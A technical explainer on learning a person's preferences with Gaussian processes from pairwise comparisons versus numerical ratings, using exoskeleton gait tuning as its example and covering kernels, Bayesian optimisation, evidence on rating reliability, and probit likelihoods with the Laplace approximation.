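# Learning preferences with Gaussian processes from pairwise comparisons instead of numerical ratings

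## Gaussian processes and the three kinds of feedback

Preference learning is the part of machine learning that infers what a person likes from their answers. Gaussian processes (GPs) are a common statistical tool for it. A GP is a probability distribution over functions, and in preference learning the function gives each option a number for how much the person values it. A GP can learn from a handful of answers because it assumes that similar options have similar values, and it provides an uncertainty for every estimate. The textbook version accepts only numbers as answers, but people often answer "I prefer A to B" or use a word such as "bad" or "good".

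Tuning a walking exoskeleton is a typical case. In *Human Preference-Based Learning for High-dimensional Optimization of Exoskeleton Walking Gaits*, Tucker, Cheng and colleagues (2020) adjusted the gait of the Atalante, a motorised frame that moves its wearer's legs, for the comfort of six able-bodied users. They could vary step length, step duration, step width, maximum step height, and the roll and pitch of the pelvis. Some exoskeleton researchers minimise the energy the wearer burns, but the Atalante does not need its wearer to put any effort into walking, so energy use does not show which gait feels best. No instrument measures comfort either, so the experimenter has to let someone walk and then ask them about it.

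Asking people for their preferences takes time, so the whole approach depends on learning as much as possible from each question. In *Rapid Online Learning of Hip Exoskeleton Assistance Preferences*, Ramella, Ijspeert and Bouri (2025) had volunteers walk for 20 seconds with one setting of a hip exoskeleton, 5 seconds without assistance and 20 seconds with another setting, and then asked, "Do you prefer A or B?" Twelve such questions took nine minutes of walking, not counting the pauses for answers.

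### Utilities, ratings, labels and comparisons

In the model, each gait x has a utility f(x), a number that is higher for gaits the user likes more. Nobody observes the user's utility function f directly. Economics gives some support for assuming that it exists. Benavoli and Azzimonti (2026), in *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes*, recall that for a finite set of options, a utility function exists exactly when the person's preferences meet two conditions. First, the person never prefers both A to B and B to A. Second, if they prefer neither A to C nor C to B, they don't prefer A to B either. Real people sometimes violate both conditions, which is one reason the models add noise to the answers.

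A rating is a number given to one gait, say 7 out of 10. The usual model is y = f(x) + ε, where y is the rating, f(x) is the utility of gait x, and ε is Gaussian noise with mean zero and variance σ².

An ordinal label also concerns one gait, but the user picks it from a short ordered list. Li, Tucker and colleagues (2020), in *ROIAL*, gave Atalante users four labels. "Very bad" meant that the gait felt so unsafe or uncomfortable that the user never wanted to repeat it. "Bad" meant that the user disliked the gait but did not feel in danger, "neutral" that they were willing to try it again, and "good" that they were willing to keep walking with it for a long time. The distances between labels are not fixed, so the step from "bad" to "neutral" may differ in size from the step from "neutral" to "good".

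In a pairwise comparison, the user states only which of two gaits is better. The answer doesn't show how good either gait is or how much they differ. Li and colleagues point out that a comparison therefore carries at most one bit of information, while a label from a list of four carries up to two.

### The prior, the kernel and the lengthscale

Rasmussen and Williams (2006), in the chapter *Regression* of their textbook on the subject, define a GP as a collection of random variables of which any finite number are jointly Gaussian. For the exoskeleton there is one random variable per gait, namely its utility. Before the user has said anything, these utilities have a prior distribution, and two functions fix it completely. One is the mean function, which modellers usually set to zero everywhere. The other is the kernel k(x, x′), which gives the covariance between the utilities of two gaits.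 A standard choice is the squared exponential kernel:

k(x, x′) = τ² exp( −½ Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)² / ℓᵢ² )

The sum runs over the adjustable parameters. τ² is the prior variance of each utility, and ℓᵢ is the lengthscale of parameter i, roughly how far one must move along that parameter before the utility can change much. With a single parameter, the utilities of two gaits one lengthscale apart have correlation 0.61, which falls to 0.14 at two lengthscales and 0.01 at three. If the lengthscale for step length is 5 cm, an opinion about a 40 cm step is very informative about a 42 cm step (correlation 0.92) but hardly informative about a 55 cm step.

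Everything the model infers about untried gaits comes through the kernel, so a bad lengthscale leads to bad predictions. Rasmussen and Williams demonstrated this by drawing data from a GP with lengthscale 1 and a noise standard deviation of 0.1, then fitting models with the lengthscale fixed at the wrong value. At 0.3, the estimated noise fell to 0.00005, and the fitted function swung sharply to match two neighbouring observations with conflicting values. At 3, the estimated noise rose to 0.89, and much of the signal was treated as noise. In practice, modellers choose the lengthscales that maximize the marginal likelihood, which is the probability of the observed data under the model. In this demonstration, it was clearly higher at the true values than at the wrong ones.

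### Regression from ratings

Suppose the user has rated n gaits, and collect the ratings in a vector y. Let K be the n × n matrix of prior covariances between the rated gaits, I the identity matrix, and k(x) the vector of covariances between some gait x and the rated ones. With a zero prior mean, the distribution of the utilities given the ratings, called the posterior, has this mean and covariance:

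μ(x) = k(x)ᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ y

c(x, x′) = k(x, x′) − k(x)ᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ k(x′)

The estimate for any gait is a weighted sum of the ratings. The weights depend on how strongly that gait correlates with the rated ones and how strongly the rated ones correlate with each other. The posterior covariance is the prior covariance minus a term for the information the ratings provide. Setting x′ equal to x gives the variance of a single utility. The amount of computation grows with the cube of n, which is manageable when the answers come from one person in one afternoon.

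Later methods lean on two properties of these formulas, or miss them when they are gone.

The posterior is exactly Gaussian. A rating is a Gaussian utility plus independent Gaussian noise, so ratings and utilities are jointly Gaussian, and fixing some jointly Gaussian variables leaves the others Gaussian. The two formulas therefore describe the posterior completely, and the marginal likelihood also has a closed form.

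The other property is that y does not appear in the formula for the covariance, so the model's remaining uncertainty depends on which gaits the user rated, not on the ratings themselves. *Gaussian Processes and Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces* (2025) explains this geometrically. The utility of an untried gait is the sum of a part that can be predicted from the observations and a remainder that is uncorrelated with them. Because the variables are jointly Gaussian, the remainder is also independent of the observations, so learning their values shifts the predictable part without changing the spread of the remainder. An experimenter can therefore work out before the first trial how much any planned set of ratings would reduce the uncertainty. This holds for a fixed kernel and noise level. If the experimenter re-estimates the lengthscales from the ratings, as most do, the ratings affect the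 uncertainty through the lengthscales.

A small example with two gaits, A and B, shows both properties. Each gait has prior mean 0 and prior variance 1, and the correlation between them is 0.5. (With one parameter and the squared exponential kernel, they are then about 1.18 lengthscales apart.) The user gives A a rating of 1, and the noise variance is 0.5, so K + σ²I is the single number 1.5.

| | Prior mean | Prior variance | Posterior mean | Posterior variance |
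|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gait A (rated 1) | 0 | 1 | 1 / 1.5 = 0.67 | 1 − 1 / 1.5 = 0.33 |
| Gait B (not rated) | 0 | 1 | 0.5 / 1.5 = 0.33 | 1 − 0.25 / 1.5 = 0.83 |

The estimate for A stays below 1 because part of the rating may be noise. B's estimate moves half as far as A's, although nobody has tried B, and B keeps most of its variance. The covariance between the two falls from 0.5 to 0.17. These figures give a probability of 0.64 that the user really likes A more than B, so a rating of one gait already supports a weak prediction of how a comparison would turn out.

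Had the user rated A at −3, the means would have been −2 and −1, but the variances would still have been 0.33 and 0.83. Garnett (2023), in the chapter *Gaussian Processes* of *Bayesian Optimization*, writes the one-observation update in a form that shows why only the means depend on the rating's value. The mean moves in proportion to how surprising the observed value is, while the standard deviation is multiplied by √(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation between the observation and the utility in question. The variances can therefore be calculated before the user gives the next rating. A second rating of A would bring them to 0.20 and 0.80, and a first rating of B would bring both to 0.31.

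### Bayesian optimisation

We often estimate utilities only to find the gait the user likes best. Bayesian optimisation does this with few trials, using the model's predictions and their uncertainty to choose each one. *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization* (Frazier, 2018) describes it as a method for functions that can be evaluated only a limited number of times, typically a few hundred at most. Its examples of what limits the number of evaluations include computing time, the cost of laboratory materials, and how many questions a human subject will tolerate.

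1. Collect ratings for a few gaits, often chosen at random.
2. Compute the posterior from all the ratings so far.
3. Score the possible next gaits with an acquisition rule, a formula that turns the posterior into a measure of how useful a trial would be, and pick the gait with the highest score.
4. Let the user try that gait and rate it, then go back to step 2 until the budget of trials runs out.

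According to *Information-theoretic Bayesian Optimization* (2025), the standard practice is to end by recommending either the best option observed so far or the option that the GP predicts to be best. When ratings are noisy, the prediction is safer because the highest rating may be partly due to luck.

A good acquisition rule has to balance trying gaits that look good with trying gaits whose quality is still uncertain. Three rules are common in the literature. Below, s(x) is the posterior standard deviation of f(x).

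Expected improvement is the average amount by which the utility of x would exceed the best value observed so far, with any shortfall counted as zero. If Δ is the posterior mean at x minus that best value, and Φ and φ are the cumulative distribution and the density of a standard Gaussian, the average works out as

EI(x) = Δ Φ(Δ / s(x)) + s(x) φ(Δ / s(x))

Expected improvement rises with both the predicted utility and the uncertainty. Frazier calls it the most commonly used rule and traces it to work by Močkus in 1975.

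The upper confidence bound rule scores x by μ(x) + β s(x), an optimistic guess at its utility, where β sets the degree of optimism. In *Gaussian Process Optimization in the Bandit Setting*, Srinivas, Kakade and colleagues (2009) proved an upper bound on the cumulative regret of a version of this rule. Cumulative regret is the total utility lost by trying options worse than the best one. For many common kernels, the bound grows more slowly than the number of trials, so the average loss per trial shrinks towards zero.

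Thompson sampling draws one random function from the posterior and tries the option where that function is highest. It sometimes picks uncertain options because their values vary widely from draw to draw. Tucker and colleagues adapted this rule for the exoskeleton.

The rules can choose differently between gaits A and B. After the single rating of A, the upper confidence bound with β = 2 is 1.82 for A and 2.16 for B, so that rule chooses B. Thompson sampling chooses A with probability 0.64 and B otherwise. Expected improvement, with the rating of 1 as the value to beat, is 0.10 for A and 0.12 for B. But the formula assumes that the best observed value is exact, and this one is partly noise. If the highest posterior mean, 0.67, is used instead, the scores become 0.23 and 0.22, which puts A narrowly ahead. Expected improvement is therefore sensitive to the benchmark, which comes from the ratings.

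### Without the number, and with many dimensions

The GP prior and kernel stay the same when the user gives comparisons or labels instead of ratings. The formula for the posterior mean no longer works, because it multiplies a matrix by a vector of ratings, and expected improvement has no best observed value to compare against. The probability of a comparison, given the utilities, is also not Gaussian in form. As Wu and Gardner (2026) note in *Knowledge Gradient for Preference Learning*, this makes the posterior non-Gaussian too, so uncertainty is no longer guaranteed to depend only on which questions the experimenter asked.

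Bayesian optimisation is difficult when the options have many adjustable dimensions, even with ratings. Frazier puts the usual limit of successful applications at about 20 parameters. Ten settings for each of the exoskeleton's six parameters already make a million gaits. Two gaits that differ by one lengthscale in a single parameter have correlation 0.61, but if they differ by that much in all six, the correlation is 0.05, and an answer about one gives almost no information about the other. Researchers have devised ways around this, but in 2020 Li and colleagues observed that most of the high-dimensional GP methods then available required quantitative feedback, so they could not be used with comparisons alone.

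## Whether people compare more reliably than they rate

An experimenter who replaces ratings with comparisons loses the exact formulas for the posterior and most of the high-dimensional methods. The usual argument for comparisons is that they should contain less error, because people have no fixed numerical scale for comfort. One user's 7 may be another user's 5, and the same user may become stricter during a session, for example after walking with a much better gait. Someone who compares two gaits judges both by the standard they hold at that moment, so no number has to keep the same meaning over time.

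Differences between people's rating scales cause errors when a researcher pools ratings from many people. They matter less for an exoskeleton model, which usually describes a single user. A user who rates every gait two points too high still puts the gaits in the right order, with the right distances between them. The relevant question for a model of one person is whether their ratings drift or scatter more than their comparisons do.

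### What the exoskeleton papers cite

Both 2020 exoskeleton papers treat it as established that preferences are more reliable than numerical scores. Tucker and colleagues cite three studies for this, and Li and colleagues cite one of the three. None of the three studies was designed to test whether a person's ratings are noisier than their comparisons.

Joachims, Granka and colleagues (2005), whom both papers cite, studied how to interpret clicks on search results. People tend to click on whatever is at the top of the list, so a click is poor evidence that a result is relevant. But if someone skips a result and clicks on a lower one, they probably prefer the lower one. Chapelle, Joachims and colleagues (2012) examined interleaving, in which a search engine mixes the results of two ranking methods into one list and counts which method's results attract more clicks. Basu, Yang and colleagues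 (2017) asked whether people want an autonomous car to drive the way they do.

The search studies support the general idea that relative judgments can stay reliable despite a bias that makes absolute ones unreliable. But that bias comes from a link's position on the page, and users don't give numerical ratings when they click. The studies therefore don't show how much error a person makes when rating a gait from 1 to 10.

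Li and colleagues assumed in their simulations that ordinal labels were five times as noisy as comparisons, reasoning that a user has to remember all earlier gaits to label consistently, but only the last two to compare them. They left measuring the noise in users' labels to future work.

### Workers who either rated or compared

Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, ran a direct test on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They recruited 100 workers for each of seven tasks and randomly gave each worker one of two versions. In one version, workers gave a number for each item, such as the age of a person in a photograph. In the other, they saw the same items in pairs and picked the item with the larger number from each pair.

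To measure errors the same way for both methods, the researchers converted the ratings into comparisons by checking which of two consecutive items a worker had rated higher. A tie counted as half an error. Both ratings in a pair come from the same worker, so differences between people's scales cannot explain the results. The table shows the figures from *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015), a longer paper on the same seven tasks.

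| Task | Errors when comparing | Errors when rating | Time for comparing version | Time for rating version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area of circles | 6% | 17% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Age from photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distance between cities | 17% | 20% | 84 s | 144 s |
| Number of spelling mistakes | 40% | 42% | 316 s | 525 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 29% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Quality of advertising taglines | 44% | 42% | 251 s | 342 s |
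| Relevance of search results | 31% | 35% | 105 s | 185 s |

Comparing produced fewer errors than rating in six of the seven tasks, but most of the gaps are small, and some figures changed between the two papers. The 2014 paper reported a 46% error for rating distances, which made that task the strongest case for comparing, but the 2015 paper reported 20%. For taglines, comparing went from a slight advantage to a slight disadvantage.

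The taglines and search results are also the only tasks about taste or opinion. They have no correct answers, so their "error" is the share of answers on which workers disagreed, and people with different tastes will disagree in either format without making a mistake. The evidence is therefore strongest for facts such as the area of a circle and weakest for the kind of judgment that preference learning needs. *Two-Sample Testing on Ranked Preference Data and the Role of Modeling Assumptions* (2020) reanalyzes six of the tasks. In the more subjective ones, direct comparisons differed more clearly from comparisons derived from ratings, but this doesn't show which format is closer to what people think.

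Workers finished the comparing version sooner mainly because it had half as many questions. Ten photographs, for example, made only five pairs. A comparison of photographs took about 6 seconds and a rating about 7. For the taglines, a comparison took about 50 seconds and a rating about 34.

The researchers then estimated the true values from the answers of five workers at a time, without converting the ratings. For city distances, the mean squared error was 0.168 with comparisons and 0.330 with ratings. For piano notes it was 0.444 and 0.508, and for spelling mistakes 0.358 and 0.350, which is practically a tie. The result for distances is surprising because individual workers had ordered the distances almost as well by rating as by comparing. The likely explanation is that workers use different scales. A worker who overestimates every distance still gets the order right, but their numbers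 distort the pooled estimate. This is a good reason to use comparisons with a crowd, but a much weaker one with a single exoskeleton user.

### The same people doing both

More recent studies have collected both ratings and comparisons from the same people. Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, worked with 15 specialists in Chinese painting, five for each of three categories of 50 paintings. The specialists first scored every painting from 1 to 5 on five criteria, such as composition and coloration. After two days of rest, they compared 612 pairs per category on the same criteria.

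The experts used the rating scale very differently, although all of them could look at reference paintings for each score. Their average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65, and the share of their scores that were either 1 or 5 ranged from 10% to 81%. The experts' rankings agreed more when they were built from comparisons than when they were built from ratings. Kendall's W, which is 0 for no agreement and 1 for identical rankings, was 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for ratings.

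The comparisons took 108 hours of expert time in total, and the ratings took only 7. Each expert scored a painting once per criterion but saw it in about 24 comparisons, so the ranking from comparisons should be steadier. A fairer test uses each expert's ratings to predict a winner or a tie for the same 612 pairs. Agreement between experts was then 0.373 for comparisons and 0.306 for ratings on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Noise in the ratings may not explain all of this gap. Two paintings often get the same score on a five-point scale, and the resulting tie counts as disagreement with any expert who saw a difference. The experts also knew the paintings better by the time they compared them.

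Part of the benefit may come from seeing two options together rather than from avoiding numbers. In *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, Song, Riley and colleagues (2025) had professional translators judge machine translations in three ways. They marked errors in one translation at a time, marked errors in two translations side by side, or chose the better of two. Each translation was judged by the same three people under all three methods. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (where 0 again means chance), was 0.235 for one translation at a time, 0.359 for side-by-side marking and 0.240 for choosing the better one when the translations were from English to German. From Chinese to English, the figures were 0.218, 0.251 and 0.238.

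Simply choosing a winner therefore helped very little. But marking errors differs from giving a rating, and the researchers deliberately picked pairs of similar quality, which are hard to tell apart. Still, the result suggests that an experimenter might get some of the advantage of comparisons by letting a user try two gaits in a row and then rate both.

Ratings and comparisons can also reflect different things. *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) collected both ratings from 1 to 7 and comparisons for the same answers by a language model. In 58% of 500 pairs, the ratings implied a different result from the direct comparison. This overstates the disagreement, because two equal ratings count as a mismatch whenever the comparison has a winner, and equal ratings are likely when about 80% of ratings are in the upper part of the scale. People also disagree with each other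 when they use the same format. A fourth annotator matched the majority of three others on only 62.7% of comparisons, even with half credit when just one side called a tie.

Noise and ties are only part of the explanation. Bansal and colleagues found cases in which annotators gave higher ratings to answers with more content but preferred the more accurate answer in a direct comparison. They also built two systems that pick the best of several answers, one trained on GPT-3.5's comparisons and the other on its ratings. When people judged the results by comparing, the system trained on comparisons beat the original model by 11.2 percentage points and the system trained on ratings beat it by 5.3. When people judged by rating, the margins were 4 points for the system trained on comparisons and 5 for the one trained on ratings. Testing with comparisons may therefore favour a system that learned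 from comparisons.

### Asking the same person again

For a model of a single user, the most relevant evidence is whether people give the same answer when asked again. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, searched a large dataset for people who had rated the same or nearly the same chatbot exchange more than once on a 100-point scale. In 136 of 683 pairs of repeated ratings, the scores differed by at least 15 points. One person rated an exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. These results show that ratings can be very unstable, but not whether they drift steadily in one direction or scatter. Drift within a session would need a different remedy, because a model could in principle estimate the trend and subtract it.

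People also change their minds when they repeat comparisons. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated a total of 75 comparisons of chatbot answers after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 68% of cases. When they had first called an answer "much better", they chose it again in 34 of 46 cases. When they had called it "slightly better", they chose it again in 17 of 29, not far from the half expected by chance. The painting experts were more consistent, making the same choice 78% to 93% of the time when a pair came up again within the comparison phase.

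Neither chatbot study had the same people repeat both formats, so the two studies cannot show which format gives more consistent answers. They do show that the reliability of a comparison depends heavily on how different the options are, and gaits become more alike as an optimiser approaches the best one.

### What a rating adds

An accurate rating also contains information that a comparison lacks. If a user gives three gaits a 9, an 8 and a 2, the experimenter learns that the second is almost as good as the first and the third is far worse. Comparisons would give only the order. Some researchers also ask how strong each preference is, as with "much better" and "slightly better" above. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), a study of language models, distinguished strong from weak preferences and also collected ratings from 1 to 5. But asking for strength brings back a small scale, which different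 people may use differently.

Ratings remain informative even when every person has their own scale. Wang and Shah (2018), in *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9*, proved this for an extreme case. Two reviewers each score one of two items, assigned at random. A reviewer's scale can be anything, as long as better items get higher scores. Neither reviewer compares the items, so a method that uses only rankings has to guess. Their method does better by picking the item with the higher score with a probability that starts at one half and rises with the gap between the scores.

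Suppose a lenient reviewer would give the good item 0.9 and the poor one 0.7, while a strict reviewer would give them 0.3 and 0.1. If the lenient reviewer gets the good item and the strict reviewer gets the poor one, the good item scores higher, 0.9 to 0.1. If they swap items, the poor item scores higher, but by less, 0.7 to 0.3. The method is more likely to pick the higher-scoring item when the gap is larger, so it does better than guessing. With one of the formulas that Wang and Shah suggest, it picks the good item 54% of the time. The gain is small, but it exists for any pair of scales. Wang and Shah assume careful reviewers and exclude quick crowd tasks, in which people's scores may contradict their own rankings.

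### When less noise outweighs less content

Suppose a user's utilities for gaits A and B differ by 0.5, and the noise in each rating has a standard deviation of 1. In each round the user tries both gaits and either rates both or picks the one that seems better. The noise in the difference between two ratings has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The table gives the probability that the experimenter identifies the better gait from the average ratings or from the majority of the comparisons.

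| | After 1 round | After 9 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings | 0.64 | 0.86 |
| Comparisons with the same noise (1.41) | 0.64 | 0.81 |
| Comparisons with half the noise (0.71) | 0.76 | 0.96 |

After one round, only the noise matters, because the experimenter uses just the order of the two ratings. Over nine rounds, the size of the ratings also helps, because one large difference can outweigh several small ones in the other direction, whereas a majority vote counts every answer equally. Halving the noise more than makes up for the information that a majority vote ignores.

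By a standard calculation, a comparison between two options of almost equal utility carries 2/π, or about 64%, of the information about their difference that two ratings with the same noise would carry. Comparisons are therefore more informative if their noise is less than about 80% of the noise in the difference between two ratings. This limit is lower for options further apart, because the user picks the same one nearly every time and the answers show little about how much better it is. The share of information falls to 44% when the utilities differ by one standard deviation of the noise, and to 13% at two.

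If all pairs within a task were equally far apart, a rough estimate from the error rates in the five Mechanical Turk tasks with correct answers is that comparisons have 61% to 88% of the noise in rating differences. So people's comparisons seem less noisy than the differences between their ratings, but not by so much that comparisons are always better.

Shah and colleagues proved that, for any number of items, the errors from comparisons and ratings depend in the same way on the number of items and the number of answers, provided the questions are evenly spread. Collecting more data therefore doesn't change which format is better. That depends only on the noise levels and the range of the utilities. But their bounds are too loose to give a usable threshold. They guarantee an advantage for comparisons only if the noise variance of ratings is at least 80 times that of comparisons.

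Comparisons can also take more effort than ratings, because each one involves two gaits and the user has to remember the first while walking with the second. In the hip exoskeleton study by Ramella and colleagues, each question took two new walks, so 12 comparisons used as many walks as 24 ratings would have. Tucker and colleagues reduced the number of walks per comparison by having users compare each gait with the previous one, which gives up to 29 comparisons from 30 gaits. Users could repeat a gait before answering. They could also state no preference, which gave the model no data.

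To compare the first gait in such a chain with the last, the model has to add up all the differences in between, along with their errors. In *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, chains were among the worst of the designs tested, and comparing all possible pairs was among the best. That analysis treats the items as unrelated, but a GP also connects similar gaits through the kernel, which should reduce the accumulated error.

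Shah and colleagues recommend trying both formats on a few questions with known answers before choosing one. Questions about comfort have no known answers, but an experimenter could have the user repeat a few ratings and comparisons early in the session and see in which format the user contradicts earlier answers more often.

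## A likelihood for comparisons and the posterior it gives

### Why wins and losses cannot serve as ratings

Turning each comparison into two ratings, 1 for the winner and 0 for the loser, would keep all the regression formulas but can give the wrong ranking. Suppose a user prefers gait A to B twice, B to C once, and C to D twice. All five answers fit the order A, B, C, D. But B's ratings are 0, 0 and 1, while C's are 0, 1 and 1, so a regression that treats the gaits as unrelated ranks C above B, even though the user chose B the only time they compared the two. This happens because B was mostly compared with the best gait and C with the worst.

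A less crude shortcut treats each answer as a measurement of the difference in utility, recording f(A) − f(B) = 1 whenever A beats B. This accounts for which item A was compared with, and the exact formulas still apply because the difference between two jointly Gaussian utilities is also Gaussian. But it assumes that every win has the same margin. If A is really 3 units better than D, each further win of A over D pulls the estimated difference towards 1, so the model gets worse as the user confirms a clear preference.

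### The probit and logistic likelihoods

Chu and Ghahramani (2005), in *Preference Learning with Gaussian Processes*, started from how a user might arrive at an answer. Suppose the user experiences gait A as f(A) + δ_A and gait B as f(B) + δ_B, where the two errors are independent and Gaussian with mean zero and variance σ². The user prefers A if the first sum is larger, which happens when δ_B − δ_A is smaller than f(A) − f(B). The difference between the errors is Gaussian with variance 2σ², so

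P(A preferred to B) = Φ( (f(A) − f(B)) / (√2 σ) )

where Φ is again the cumulative distribution of a standard Gaussian. Statisticians call this a probit likelihood. If σ² = 0.5, the denominator is 1. The user then picks A with probability 0.5 when the utilities are equal, 0.84 when A is better by 1, and 0.98 when it is better by 2. Beyond that the probability hardly changes, so an easy win no longer counts against a large difference. The model draws new errors for every comparison, which allows a user to answer differently when the same pair comes up again.

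Other errors give other curves. Benavoli and Azzimonti explain that errors from a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided distribution often used for extreme values, lead to the logistic likelihood

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp( −(f(A) − f(B)) / s ))

where s is the scale of the errors. Both forms are much older than their use with GPs. The probit version goes back to Thurstone's work of 1927, and the logistic one is the Bradley-Terry model of 1952.

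With s set to about 0.59 times √2σ, the two curves never differ by more than one percentage point, but the ratio between their probabilities becomes large for very surprising answers. When one gait is better by four times √2σ, the probability that the user picks the worse gait is about 1 in 32,000 under the probit likelihood and about 1 in 900 under the logistic likelihood. An accidental wrong answer therefore distorts the estimated utilities less under the logistic likelihood.

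### One comparison, worked exactly

The posterior is proportional to the prior times the likelihood. For a numerical rating, both are bell curves, and so is their product. The likelihood of a comparison is a smooth step that rises from 0 to 1 as the winner's lead grows. Multiplying a bell curve by this step shrinks one side and leaves the other nearly intact, so the posterior is lopsided rather than Gaussian.

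Take two gaits whose utilities are independent before the first answer, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and let σ² be 0.5. The user prefers A to B. It is easiest to follow the sum and the difference of the two utilities, which are independent of each other and both have prior variance v = 2. The likelihood involves only the difference, and its exact posterior mean and variance are

mean = √(2/π) · v / √(1 + v) = 0.92

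variance = v − (2/π) · v² / (1 + v) = 1.15

The sum keeps its mean of 0 and variance of 2, because the answer doesn't show whether both gaits are good or both are bad. Each utility is half the sum plus or minus half the difference, so the posterior means are 0.46 for A and −0.46 for B, and each variance is (2 + 1.15) / 4 = 0.79. One rating of A with the same noise would have reduced A's variance to 0.33.

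The remaining uncertainty also depends on the user's answers. Suppose they compare A and B a second time. If A wins again, which has probability 0.73, the variance of the difference falls from 1.15 to 0.94. If B wins, it falls to 0.58, because a split result suggests that the gaits are about equally good. So before the user answers, an experimenter can only average over the two possible variances.

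### The Laplace approximation

For a longer list of comparisons, the exact posterior mean requires an integral with one dimension per comparison, and no simple formula exists. Chu and Ghahramani approximated the posterior with a Gaussian fitted at its peak, using a five-step method. As before, K is the matrix of prior covariances between the gaits in the data, and k(x) holds the covariances between gait x and those gaits.

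1. **Write down the objective.** For comparison number j, let z_j be the winner's utility minus the loser's, divided by √2σ. The peak of the posterior is the vector of utilities f that minimises

   S(f) = −Σ_j ln Φ(z_j) + ½ fᵀ K⁻¹ f

The sum is large when the utilities make the user's answers unlikely, and the last term is large when the utilities are unlikely under the prior. Chu and Ghahramani proved that S is convex, so a search cannot get stuck in a local minimum that is not the global minimum.

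2. **Find the peak.** Newton's method, which repeatedly fits a quadratic to S and jumps to its lowest point, leads to a solution f̂ = Kβ. The vector β has one entry per gait. Every win adds φ(z) / (√2σ Φ(z)) to that entry and every loss subtracts it, where φ is the standard Gaussian density.

3. **Measure the curvature.** Let Λ be the matrix of second derivatives of the sum in step 1, calculated at the peak. The covariance of the fitted Gaussian is (K⁻¹ + Λ)⁻¹. A sharply curved peak gives small variances.

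4. **Predict.** For any gaits x and x′, tried or not, the approximate posterior is

   μ(x) = k(x)ᵀ β

   c(x, x′) = k(x, x′) − k(x)ᵀ (I + ΛK)⁻¹ Λ k(x′)

The predicted probability that the user prefers x to x′ is Φ( (μ(x) − μ(x′)) / √(2σ² + w) ), where w is the posterior variance of f(x) − f(x′).

5. **Fit the kernel parameters.** Repeat the earlier steps with different lengthscales and noise levels, and keep the values that maximise the approximate evidence, another name for the marginal likelihood:

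   P(answers) ≈ exp(−S(f̂)) · |I + KΛ|^(−1/2)

Chu and Ghahramani derived the gradient of the evidence, so a program can climb towards the maximum without trying every combination of hyperparameters. They advise starting from several points because the evidence, unlike S, can have more than one peak.

The formulas in step 4 have the same shape as those for ratings, with β replacing (K + σ²I)⁻¹y, so the kernel still spreads what the user said about one gait to similar gaits. Instead of ratings, the formulas use weights that are larger when an answer is more surprising. With √2σ = 1, a win has a weight of 0.80 if the two gaits are equal, 0.06 if the winner is ahead by 2, and 2.37 if the winner is behind by 2.

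This corrects the ranking in the first example, where the user preferred A to B twice, B to C once and C to D twice. If the four utilities are independent in the prior, each with variance 1, then at the posterior's peak B's utility is again higher than C's, though only by 0.02 when σ² = 0.5. Halving the standard deviation of the noise widens the gap to 0.29.

In the two-gait example, the Laplace approximation gives the utilities means of 0.38 and −0.38, with variances of 0.77. The variances are close to the exact 0.79, but the means are too close to zero. The approximation uses the peak of the posterior as its mean, but the exact posterior of the difference has a longer tail toward larger leads for A, so its mean is farther from zero than its peak.

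The approximate evidence in that example is 0.49. The exact value is 0.5 for every lengthscale and noise level, because a prior mean of zero makes both gaits equally likely to win the first comparison. One comparison therefore contains no information about the kernel, which can only be learned from patterns across several answers, such as gaits with similar step lengths winning repeatedly.

As with ratings, the computing time grows with the cube of the number of different gaits, but the number of comparisons affects it much less. A user who compares 20 gaits in all possible pairs gives 190 answers, but K is still a 20 × 20 matrix. When Chu and Ghahramani added comparisons in a text-retrieval test, the time per fit hardly changed, while a competing method's time grew roughly with the square of the number of comparisons.

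### A test on five datasets

Chu and Ghahramani compared their method with constraint classification, which turns each comparison into two labelled examples and trains a support vector machine, a classifier that maximizes the gap between two classes. They took five standard regression datasets and used the known target values to decide which item in each pair should win. They tested each method on 20,000 further pairs and repeated the experiment 20 times. The table gives the average share of wrong predictions for the support vector machine, a GP with one lengthscale, and a GP with a separate lengthscale for each feature.

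| Dataset | Training pairs | Features | Support vector machine | GP, one lengthscale | GP, separate lengthscales |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pyrimidines | 100 | 27 | 16.0% | 14.4% | 16.6% |
| Triazines | 300 | 60 | 20.4% | 17.8% | 18.3% |
| Machine CPU | 500 | 6 | 15.3% | 12.1% | 12.9% |
| Boston housing | 700 | 13 | 13.3% | 12.9% | 10.4% |
| Abalone | 1,000 | 10 | 18.8% | 17.3% | 17.4% |

The GP with one lengthscale made fewer errors on every dataset, and the difference was statistically significant on triazines, machine CPU and abalone. Boston housing was the only dataset where separate lengthscales clearly helped. They made the predictions worse on pyrimidines, probably because 100 comparisons are too few to fit 27 lengthscales.

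Each "preference" in this test came from comparing two known numbers, not from a person's judgement, so the answers contained no mistakes and always fitted a single ranking. The results show that a pairwise GP can recover a utility function from comparisons if one exists, but they are not evidence that a walker's answers come from such a function.

### More accurate posteriors

The exact posterior has a known, usable structure. Benavoli and colleagues (2020), in *Preferential Bayesian optimisation with Skew Gaussian Processes*, proved that a GP prior and the probit likelihood give a skew Gaussian process, a generalisation of the GP that allows lopsided distributions.

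Each answer has a lead, which is the winner's utility minus the loser's as the user felt them, errors included. If we could measure these leads, the ordinary regression formulas would give an exact Gaussian posterior. But we learn from the answers only that every lead was positive, so the exact posterior is the Gaussian prior on the utilities, conditioned on a set of correlated Gaussian variables all being positive.

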